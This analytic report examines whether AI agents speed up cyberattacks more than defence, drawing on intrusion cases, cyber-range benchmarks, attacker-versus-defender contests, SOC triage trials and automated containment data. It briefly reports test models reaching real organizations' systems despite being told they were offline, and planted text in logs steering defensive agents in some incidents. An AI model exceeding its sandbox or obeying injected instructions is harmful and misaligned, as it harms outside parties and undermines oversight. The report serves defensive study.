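The four cases became known because the attackers used a monitored service, the victim investigated in unusual depth, or somebody demanded a ransom. A spy who runs an open-weight model on private computers and copies documents quietly could avoid all three. Even if the victim found the intrusion, the logs might not show whether a person or an agent ran the commands.

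Failed attacks rarely make the news. Suppose agents attack 100 companies. Security software stops 80 of the attacks on the first machine, and the companies reinstall that machine without investigating further. Another 15 attacks end with ransom notes, and five remain undiscovered. If reports come only from the 15, agents appear to succeed every time, although they failed in 80% of attacks. The reports would also miss the five stealthiest attacks. We therefore can't estimate from the four published cases how often AI agents get in or how long their intrusions typically last.

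These attacks show that agents can carry out most of a complex intrusion, from exploring a network to taking control of it, with few human decisions or none. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading AI laboratory that had given them long reasoning time and no safeguards, so that case is better evidence of what was possible in July 2026 than of what most criminals could do. It is less clear how much faster agents are than people. The two-week figure in Unit 42's case is an estimate, and no human team attacked Hugging Face under the same conditions.

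The defenders' side of the Hugging Face case may be easier to test again. Hatagale suggests that other companies use the recorded attack as an exercise and check which of the roughly 17,600 actions would set off their own alarms. The recorded attacker can't react to being caught, and companies with different systems would have to adapt the recording. But every company could then face the same attacker at the same speed, which real intrusions don't allow.

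## What do tests of AI hacking ability say about attack speed?

Comparing how fast AI models attack requires a test that gives every model the same target, because no two victims of real intrusions are alike. The simplest tests are hacking puzzles that each need one skill, such as finding the flaw in a single program. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an agent has to work through over many steps. In attack-and-defense contests, AI agents try to break into machines that other AI agents are protecting.

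Most of these tests leave out the defender's half of the race, as the table shows for the tests in this section.

| Test | Live defender | What an alert costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | none | nothing |
| The Last Ones (simulated network) | none | nothing |
| Zero Energy (simulated network) | automated controls, but no security team | nobody responds |
| Attack-and-defense contest | an AI agent that repairs flaws | no points |

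### Puzzles

A typical puzzle hides a short secret text on a vulnerable system, and a model solves the puzzle by retrieving it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. The easiest puzzles suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest require ten or more years in the field. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

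Hacking puzzles are scored by the share of attempts that succeed, so a model that takes five minutes can get the same score as one that takes five hours. The puzzles also represent defensive monitoring poorly, as AISI acknowledged in a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

The best models now solve nearly all of some sets of hacking puzzles. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that the model averaged a 100% success rate both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that such puzzles may soon be too easy to tell models apart. Models still have room to improve on harder sets. On ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, the best result listed in the July 2026 review *Cyber-Capable AI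 Agents* is 157 of 898 tasks, by Claude Mythos Preview.

Irregular also tests evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If that holds outside the puzzles, newer models are getting better at breaking in but not at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the older model did worse on tasks that needed quick decisions. An intruder has to make many such decisions once a defender starts locking accounts.

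### The simulated networks

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps in a fixed order, starting with initial access, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

| Model | Date | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.8 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
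| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | stalled at about step 11, with up to 100 million tokens |

The results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the rest come from AISI. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs.

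Success depends heavily on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of leveling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which even a small criminal group could afford.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to success, so there is no fixed sequence of steps to count. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, which AISI tested with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The times and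 costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in 20. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

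### Five hours or fifteen

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median of 15.4 hours better represents a typical run. Some news coverage compared the fastest time with the five months AISI needed to build the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it.

The clock covers roughly the same period as time to impact, because a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They started much like an intruder who already had a foothold but no passwords. Their median time is close to the average of almost 17 hours that Huntress measured for ransomware groups. But those groups attacked ordinary companies, many of them poorly protected, while Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, so the models may well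 need less time on a typical company's network.

GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. At the median, both cost $10 to $11 per hour, so if they are priced similarly, the newer model probably finished sooner because it needed fewer attempts and hit fewer dead ends, not because it worked through them faster.

An attacker could go faster by running several copies of a model at once. The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took from 5 hours 18 minutes to more than 15.4 hours. An attacker who started all 12 together and stopped the rest when one succeeded would have finished in 5 hours 18 minutes, for about $600. Twelve agents would also set off roughly 12 times as many alerts as one. Nobody would have reacted to those alerts in Zero Energy, but a company's security team could easily use them to stop the attack before it finished.

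Success rates don't show how much such differences in time matter. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the network in every completed run. But if a defender takes a median of 10 hours to detect an intruder and responds instantly, and both sides' times are exponentially distributed, the defender would finish first 81% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 61% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

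### Time horizons measure difficulty

Researchers often summarize a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. They time skilled people on many tasks, let the model try each one, and fit a curve such as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model that completes 80% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks has a horizon of about 14 hours.

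The hours in a model's horizon are the time a person would need, and they measure how hard a task is. A model with a 14-hour horizon might finish a 14-hour task in 20 minutes or in two days. A test that recorded only successes would rank the two Astra models equal on Zero Energy, but one took almost three times as long as the other.

A longer horizon can go with a slower attack. If a model works alone and generates tokens at a constant rate, a token budget ten times as large lets it solve harder tasks but can take ten times as long to use up. But an agent with a long horizon also needs a person's help less often, so the attack spends less time waiting, and this saves more time when the person is asleep.

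METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours. For cyber tasks, Help Net Security reported in May that AISI's estimates were consistent with METR's earlier software figure of a doubling about every 4.2 months, or roughly sevenfold growth in a year.

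The Last Ones gives a rough estimate of Mythos Preview's time horizon. The model completed this network attack, which takes an expert 20 hours, in 6 of 10 runs. If the network were a typical task, the model's horizon would be somewhat above 20 hours. This estimate is uncertain because 6 successes in 10 runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, and a horizon should be based on many different tasks. The Astra models presumably have longer horizons, since they solved a harder network every time.

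### AI attackers against AI defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI as both attacker and defender in 23 matches on Hack The Box, an online platform where people practice hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team ran two agents at once, one attacking the opponent's machine and one protecting its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

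The defending agent started with full control of its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's network address. The 23 matches produced 46 attacks and 46 defenses.

| Outcome | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker gains full control | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender finds a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender repairs a flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repairs a flaw and keeps every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
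| Defender does both and also keeps the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders repaired flaws almost twice as often as attackers got in, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Defenders lost that lead when they also had to keep the machine's services running. Only 23.9% of them managed both, while 28.3% of attackers got in. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them. Services also decided most of the 11 matches that had a winner, and only three were won by capturing a secret text from the opponent's machine.

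Forty-six attacks are too few to support Balassone and colleagues' description of the result as near-parity. When defenders also had to keep services running, the gap between attackers' and defenders' success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. The 46 results also aren't independent, because in 16 of the 23 matches either both teams managed a repair or neither did.

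The two success rates also don't add up to 100%, because both sides can fail on the same machine. Attackers got into 13 machines and defenders met the strictest standard on seven. On the other 26, more than half of the total, the attacker didn't get in, and the defender either found nothing to repair or broke a service. These 26 count as defensive failures under the strictest standard, even though a company hasn't lost when its attackers give up.

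The 15-minute limit on each round matters most for the question of speed. Many attacks ran out of time partway through, and a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy lasted as long as 62 such rounds. A short round helps the side that needs fewer steps, which here was the defender. The defending agents also knew an attack was under way and could start repairs immediately, so the test left out detection time, which is usually the longest part of a defender's work. People had to step in when agents got stuck. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and would like defenders to adopt it.

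The contest is still useful evidence that a fast-acting AI defender can do damage of its own. Any count of successful defenses that ignores this damage will overstate how well the defender performed.

### When criminals get the same models

The strongest results above come from models that criminals can't download, and AISI switched off the safeguards for its tests. Open-weight models can be downloaded, and users can remove any safeguards they have. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that these models trail the best closed models by six to seven months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from puzzles and the seven-month figure from ranges, where the agent has to carry out a plan over many steps.

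Open-weight models can catch up quickly. In July, the US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20 out of 41. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

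Epoch AI's estimate suggests that open-weight models lag the best closed models by six to seven months. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, was available by September 2026, so an open-weight model with the same ability would arrive around March or April 2027. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.2 months, this lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight model can.

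Some criminals will be earlier than that date and others later. Spies had already persuaded Claude to help them in 2025, so a determined group doesn't have to wait for open weights. One that does wait will still need practice and either suitable hardware or a rented server. Price won't hold it back for long, because AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

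During those months defenders can use the stronger model, but this helps them only if they have it running and their provider lets them use it for security work. A company that takes a year to replace an old VPN gateway will still be using it when the new attackers arrive.

### What carries over to real networks

None of these tests measures whether AI speeds up attackers more than the defenders who must detect them. Zero Energy times an attacker who has no opponent, and the contest includes an opponent but does not test detection. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* notes that there is no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work. The review also keeps puzzle scores, success rates and time horizons separate instead of merging them into one trend, because they measure different things. It is a preprint by one author and relies partly on companies' preliminary accounts of incidents, but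 the tests in this section support its claim that a common measure is missing.

Real networks differ from the simulated ones in ways that can make an attack slower or faster. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud services or real users. An agent has less to search, but it can't phone an employee or use a careless administrator's cloud key, which are among the quickest ways into a real company. It also had no internet access. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right about the models' ability to break in, but the test didn't include a security team, so it doesn't show that they would get past one.

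Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's results, probably because the two concern different things. Irregular's tests include attacks on widely used products, and a well-made product may have no usable flaw. A whole network gives an attacker many more chances, such as a reused password or an account with too many rights.

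Some evidence from outside the tests suggests that they differ from reality in more than their lack of real users and live defenders. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. In six of them, models that had been told they were in an offline simulation reached the systems of three real organizations. In some of these cases, basic weaknesses in access control were enough. These figures don't give a success rate, since most of the models never went near a real system, but the six cases show that skills from a test can work on a live network without adaptation.

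A real network may also hold traces of earlier intruders, whereas test organizers can reset the target before every run. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on a target. A company that only partly cleans up an intrusion can therefore make the next agent's attack faster.

The comparison between models on the same network is probably the result that carries over best to other networks. Zero Energy leaves out the same things for both Astra models, so the newer one is very likely the faster attacker elsewhere too. How much faster is harder to know, because a security team would interrupt some runs and might sooner notice the agent that acts more often per hour.

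## How much faster does AI make detection and response?

The AI agents that attacked the simulated networks had no security team working against them. A company with a security operations center has analysts who might stop them, and those analysts now use AI as well. An alert passes through five steps there:

- collection: software records logins, programs and network connections, and flags the suspicious ones
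- triage: an analyst takes a first look at each alert and closes or escalates it
- investigation: a more experienced analyst works out what happened
- decision: somebody chooses what to do about it
- containment: the team cuts off the machines and accounts that the attacker controls

Detection consists of collection, triage and investigation, and response consists of decision and containment. Most published claims about AI concern only one of these steps, and making one step much faster may shorten the whole process very little.

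### Collection

CrowdStrike's threat hunters look for intruders in its customers' networks. CrowdStrike reports that its systems analyze 7 trillion events a day, such as logins and program starts, and that automated sorting reduces these to 14 million leads. The hunters send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly 100 a day, one for every 140,000 leads.

People could not do this sorting, because at one minute per lead it would take more than 29,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Without software the step would not happen, so it makes little sense to ask how many hours AI saves here. The software is also older than chatbots. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews research on AI for screening alerts that goes back to 2015.

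### One real lead in 140,000

Almost every lead is harmless, and this limits what any detector can do. Suppose 100 of a day's 14 million leads come from real intrusions. Bayes' rule gives the share of a detector's alarms that are real:

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of leads that come from intrusions (1 in 140,000), d is the share of those leads that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless leads that it flags (the false-alarm rate). The table assumes that the detector flags all 100 real leads, that an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, and that analysts work eight-hour shifts.

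| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Analysts needed for the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140,000 | 0.07% | 2,917 |
| 0.1% | 14,000 | 0.7% | 292 |
| 0.01% | 1,400 | 6.7% | 29 |
| 0.001% | 140 | 42% | 3 |

A detector that judges 99.9% of harmless leads correctly still raises 140 false alarms for every real one. An analyst who has dismissed that many false alarms probably won't look closely at the next alert.

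Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded when the field was young that the false-alarm rate, rather than the share of intrusions a system catches, limits its performance. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required false-alarm rate may be unattainably low in some cases.

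Probably more than 1 in 140,000 of CrowdStrike's leads are real, because one intrusion can set off many leads but the customer gets only one notification. If each notification rests on 100 leads, 10,000 of the day's leads are real, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make 42% of alarms real instead of 0.7%. Software that groups related leads also spares analysts from judging them one by one.

A second filter also helps. If each filter mistakenly passes 1% of the harmless leads it receives, and their errors are independent, only 0.01% get through both. But their errors are rarely independent, since an administrator's strange but legitimate script may well pass both.

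AI also gives defenders more leads to check. CrowdStrike reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate people do. Attackers run some of those agents, but customers' own staff presumably use many of them for programming and administration. If the number of harmless leads doubles and the false-alarm rate stays the same, analysts get twice as many false alarms, so defenders' software has to improve just to keep the analysts' workload constant.

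### Triage

Language models can triage alerts in a new way, by looking up an alert's context as an analyst would. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this by replaying four days of recorded network activity, including one multi-stage attack, through a working log-search system. Each AI agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for and whether to close or escalate the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

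The researchers compared five common designs for such agents, all running on the same model. The best one missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents often closed an alert because a search found nothing. When searches for surrounding activity found no records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. A careful analyst would check that she had searched the right log and the right hour before closing the alert.

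Telling an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One design that reviewed its decisions corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Another, which wrote itself questions to check its decisions, corrected 25 mistakes but made 132 correct decisions wrong. Both mostly reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which splits the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, and a third, which doesn't share the first one's reasoning, argues against the proposal. A fourth acts as judge and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to people. It also worked nearly as well with a small open-weight model.

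These figures imply that AIDA escalated about 230 alerts, of which about 12 were harmless. An analyst would find a real attack in 95% of the alerts she opened, which is an excellent result. But 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts is a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. At that rate, 14 million leads a day would produce about 164,000 false escalations. The 95% figure is so high partly because 18% of the alerts in the test were real. A company would need to filter its raw leads much more strictly before running such a system on them.

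The sample is also narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden directories and WordPress weaknesses, and only two from an attacker gaining a more powerful account. All 225 belong to one attack, so missing 40% of the alerts doesn't mean missing 40% of attacks. The team designed AIDA after studying the failures on these same alerts, so it may do worse on others.

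Agents do much better when they are given the evidence than when they have to find it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96% of alerts correctly on one set and 89% (31 of 35) on another. Tsegai and colleagues point out that this benchmark supplies a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. These better results suggest that current agents interpret evidence better than they search for it.

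### What a randomized trial of triage found

Microsoft has run the most careful experiment on human analysts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 professional analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not, with pay that depended on speed and accuracy. The trial assigned them at random to three groups:

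- 52 analysts worked through the emails in random order without AI
- 56 saw the emails that Microsoft's AI agent considered malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons
- 59 got the emails in the agent's order but did not know that AI was involved

With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But analysts who could see its verdicts spent about as long on each email as unaided ones (50.5 seconds against 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance). In practice, Microsoft's product closes the emails the agent classifies as harmless, so nobody reads them. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this and the other 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

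The analysts gained mainly by reading fewer emails, which can still shorten detection time a great deal. Suppose 100 emails are waiting, 12 of them malicious, and an analyst reads one per minute. In random order, a malicious email waits about 50 minutes on average. If the agent puts all 12 first, the average wait falls to about six minutes, even though the analyst reads at the same speed.

The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the trial's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. Bono also calculated the gain for an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails and is wrong about a fifth of the emails it labels malicious. With that agent, the gain falls to 3.1 times if one email in five is malicious. Analysts using it would have caught 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for unaided analysts, though a difference that size could be due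 to chance.

To see how much analysts trusted the agent, Bono planted false verdicts. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed it 46% of the time, while unaided analysts missed such emails 17% of the time. Bono takes this as support for not showing people the emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it anyway. That is reasonable as long as the agent rarely misses anything, but if an attacker learns to write emails that the agent clears, no person will be checking them. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, though the random assignment and published failures make this stronger evidence than most vendor figures.

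### Investigation

The best experiment on investigating escalated alerts comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) and Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst. In July and August 2025, they randomly assigned 148 security operations and incident response workers to work with or without Dropzone's product. The control group used two standard tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025). Everyone investigated two alerts, one about unauthorized access to cloud storage and one about failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords.

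The AI group finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second, and was 22% and 29% more accurate. If the speed figures mean less time, the group worked 1.8 times as fast on the first alert and 2.6 times as fast on the second. If they mean higher speed, the factors are 1.45 and 1.61. Two alerts are a small sample of what analysts see, and both involved popular cloud services that an AI product is likely to handle well. The Cloud Security Alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the research, but Dropzone is a member of the alliance and supported the project.

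The gain seems smaller in real working conditions. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared organizations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant with others that did not. Three months after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was 30% shorter than in the comparison group. They warn that unobserved differences prevent a firm causal conclusion. For instance, an organization that buys an AI assistant may also have hired more analysts that quarter. The study also predates the current models.

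The time alerts spend waiting is a likely reason that AI produces smaller gains at work than in experiments. Suppose an alert waits three hours in a queue and then takes 40 minutes to investigate. Cutting the investigation by 61% saves 24 minutes, or 11% of the total. Software that starts on the alert within five minutes would save almost three hours, even if it investigated no faster than a person.

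Analysts have also been slow to hand over much of their work to AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months. That is about seven queries per analyst per month, which can't have saved much time. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and polishing their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

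Another study it covers tested summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, but summaries that analysts wrote with the AI reduced their effort. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners and found that most valued language models for reporting and for summarizing threat information, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

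Analysts write reports largely after the attacker has gone, so an hour saved on a report helps with the next alert, not the current one. Caution about using AI agents may be sensible given how many alerts the simpler designs missed, but it means that the time savings from experiments are not yet typical of everyday work.

### Acting without asking

The largest measured time savings are in containment, where software such as Microsoft's Defender can now cut a workstation off from the network without waiting for a person. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, in which a malicious file on one computer used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more malware. After the first serious alerts, Defender took 102 seconds to link them and select the machine for isolation, and another 26 seconds to finish isolating it.

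The response to the QNET attack took 128 seconds, 102 of which went into deciding. This doesn't include the time before the alert, which came between one and 53 minutes after the malicious file was opened, since Microsoft's timeline places the opening between 08:30 and 09:22. Microsoft also picked the incident, but its older account, based on 2024 data, reported an average of three minutes for halting ransomware attacks, which suggests that QNET was not a fluke.

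ReliaQuest (2026), which sells an AI platform for security operations, reports that containing a threat takes an average of four minutes with AI and automation among its own customers, compared with 16 hours by hand. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), the company's annual threat report, draws on thousands of incidents that it investigated in 2025.

The speedup ReliaQuest reports has changed a lot in a year. For 2024, it reported "as little as 3 minutes" with automation and 6.3 hours without, a factor of 126. The newer figures give a factor of 240, but only because the manual time more than doubled. The mix of incidents or customers probably changed, since people are unlikely to have become that much slower in a year. This would happen if customers automated their easy cases and left the hard ones to people. The 2026 announcement also describes the 16-hour manual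 time as "up to" in one place and as an average in another.

Even so, cutting response time from hours to minutes can determine whether the defender stops an attack. If a ransomware group needs 17 hours, the average Huntress measured, and the defender recognizes the intrusion after 8, a 16-hour response would finish 7 hours too late. A four-minute response would finish with almost 9 hours to spare. Against a thief who copies the data within 72 minutes, only faster detection would help, because the same defender would not recognize the intrusion until hours after the theft.

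### The cost of cutting off the wrong machine

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models as AI agents on 40 simulated incidents each. Each attack ran from a phishing email through a stolen password to data theft over as many as 15 steps. The agents could search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Barnes counted how often an agent took at least one containment action against something harmless.

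| Model | Took any containment action | First action, average step | At least one wrong action, all incidents | Wrong action, among incidents where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 4.1 | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 9.0 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 8.6 | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 10.6 | 45% | 72% |

The last column follows from the others. Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with better restraint than GPT-5.2, since it waited longer and made mistakes in fewer incidents. But when Sonnet 4.5 did act, it cut off something harmless 72% of the time, not much less than GPT-5.2. Its lower error rate comes mostly from the 15 incidents in which it did nothing, which let the simulated attacker continue. Whenever they acted, all four models identified the real threat and cut it off, but they also cut off some harmless targets.

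These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be more careful. Barnes's scoring also penalized wrong actions but not missed ones. But commercial products avoid wrong actions mainly by acting only when confidence is high. Microsoft says it sets Defender's threshold for isolating a device to keep precision at 99%, so about one isolation in 100 hits a machine that was fine. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the software stops. If 200 machines are under attack and Defender isolates 101, 100 of them correctly, its precision is 99% but half of the attacks continue.

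Microsoft limits the damage from mistakes in other ways. Automatic isolation currently covers workstations and ends after a set time, and staff can release a machine earlier. For critical machines, Microsoft's documentation describes more selective blocking that is meant to stop an attack without disrupting work.

How sure software should be before it acts depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong isolation costs C and waiting for a person to check costs L on average when the attack is real, then isolating at once is cheaper when the probability of a real attack is above

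C / (C + L)

Suppose cutting off an innocent laptop costs $500 in lost work (C), and a successful attack costs $50,000. If a slow attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding while an analyst checks, the expected loss from waiting (L) is $2,500, and the software should cut off the laptop when the probability of an attack is above 17%. If a fast attacker has a 50% chance, L is $25,000 and the threshold falls to 2%. For a server that runs a production line, where C is $200,000, the threshold against the same fast attacker is 89%. Faster attackers therefore justify acting on weaker evidence, at least on laptops.

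Attackers can also exploit automated response. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS paper, describes an attacker who deliberately produces evidence strong enough to trigger automatic containment, so that the company's own defenses lock out its staff. An AI agent that reads an attacker's emails and logs can also encounter instructions planted there. In Barnes' tests, planted text that fitted the context steered the models in 15% to 25% of incidents. Requiring approval before software isolates certain systems protects against both tricks but slows the response to a real attack.

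After containing an attack, defenders also have to clean up. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on this work, using ten simulated cloud machines and 280 expert-written checkpoints. The agents reliably found the problems an alert had pointed to, but struggled to search for others and to remove everything the attacker had left. That would be a serious weakness against attackers like those in Unit 42's September case, whose agents had set up several overlapping ways to get back in.

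### Nights, weekends and approvals

Sophos reports that 88% of ransomware is launched outside business hours. With a 40-hour working week, those hours make up 76% of the total, so about 76% of attacks launched at random times would also fall in them. Criminals do seem to prefer those hours, but less strongly than the 88% alone suggests.

It hardly matters to the defender whether the timing is deliberate. A company whose analysts work office hours has nobody watching for three quarters of the week, and automatic containment saves the most time at such companies. Software that isolates a machine in two minutes could remove almost all of the 64 hours Schwartau counted between Friday evening and Monday morning, but only if the company permits it to. At Hugging Face, a language model helped uncover the intrusion, but no alert had paged the on-call staff over the weekend.

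Feminella and Keyes consider older automation too slow for the fastest attacks because its fixed scripts need constant upkeep and still rely on people to follow through. They recommend letting software disable accounts and isolate machines immediately when the evidence is strong. ReliaQuest sells such software, but the advice is sound because a slow approval cancels most of the time the software saves.

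### What IBM's comparison can and cannot show

IBM publishes the most quoted evidence for the benefits of defensive AI. Its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) draws on the company's yearly study of 602 organizations that had suffered a data breach. The average breach cost $4.99 million and lasted 247 days. IBM credits AI and automation in security with saving an average of $1.93 million per breach.

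IBM did not assign the AI at random, so firms that use a lot of it may also have more money, a night shift, up-to-date software and working backups, all of which make a breach cheaper. Suppose AI has no effect, and well-run firms lose $3.4 million per breach while badly run ones lose $6.6 million. If 80% of the AI users and 20% of the other firms are well run, the AI users lose $4.04 million on average and the others $5.96 million. The gap is $1.92 million, almost exactly IBM's figure. If half the firms use AI, the overall average is $5 million.

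Good management could explain the whole gap only if it were very strongly linked to AI use, so AI probably saves something. Other biases would hide some of AI's benefit. Large companies can better afford AI, but they also hold more data and so suffer costlier breaches. And if AI stops an intrusion before anyone steals data, the firm has no breach and doesn't enter IBM's sample.

The saving is also in dollars, which don't convert neatly into speed, since a firm might save money because it kept its customers or because its lawyers charged less. The Microsoft and Cloud Security Alliance experiments are better evidence that AI speeds up analysts because they used random assignment, although they cover single tasks and IBM covers whole breaches. IBM's survey is more useful for showing who has the tools. Half of the breached organizations had deployed AI agents to hunt, respond to or contain threats.

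### Firms that adopt late

Averages from well-equipped companies are a poor guide to the other half. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls the firms that lag behind "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey that the paper cites, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

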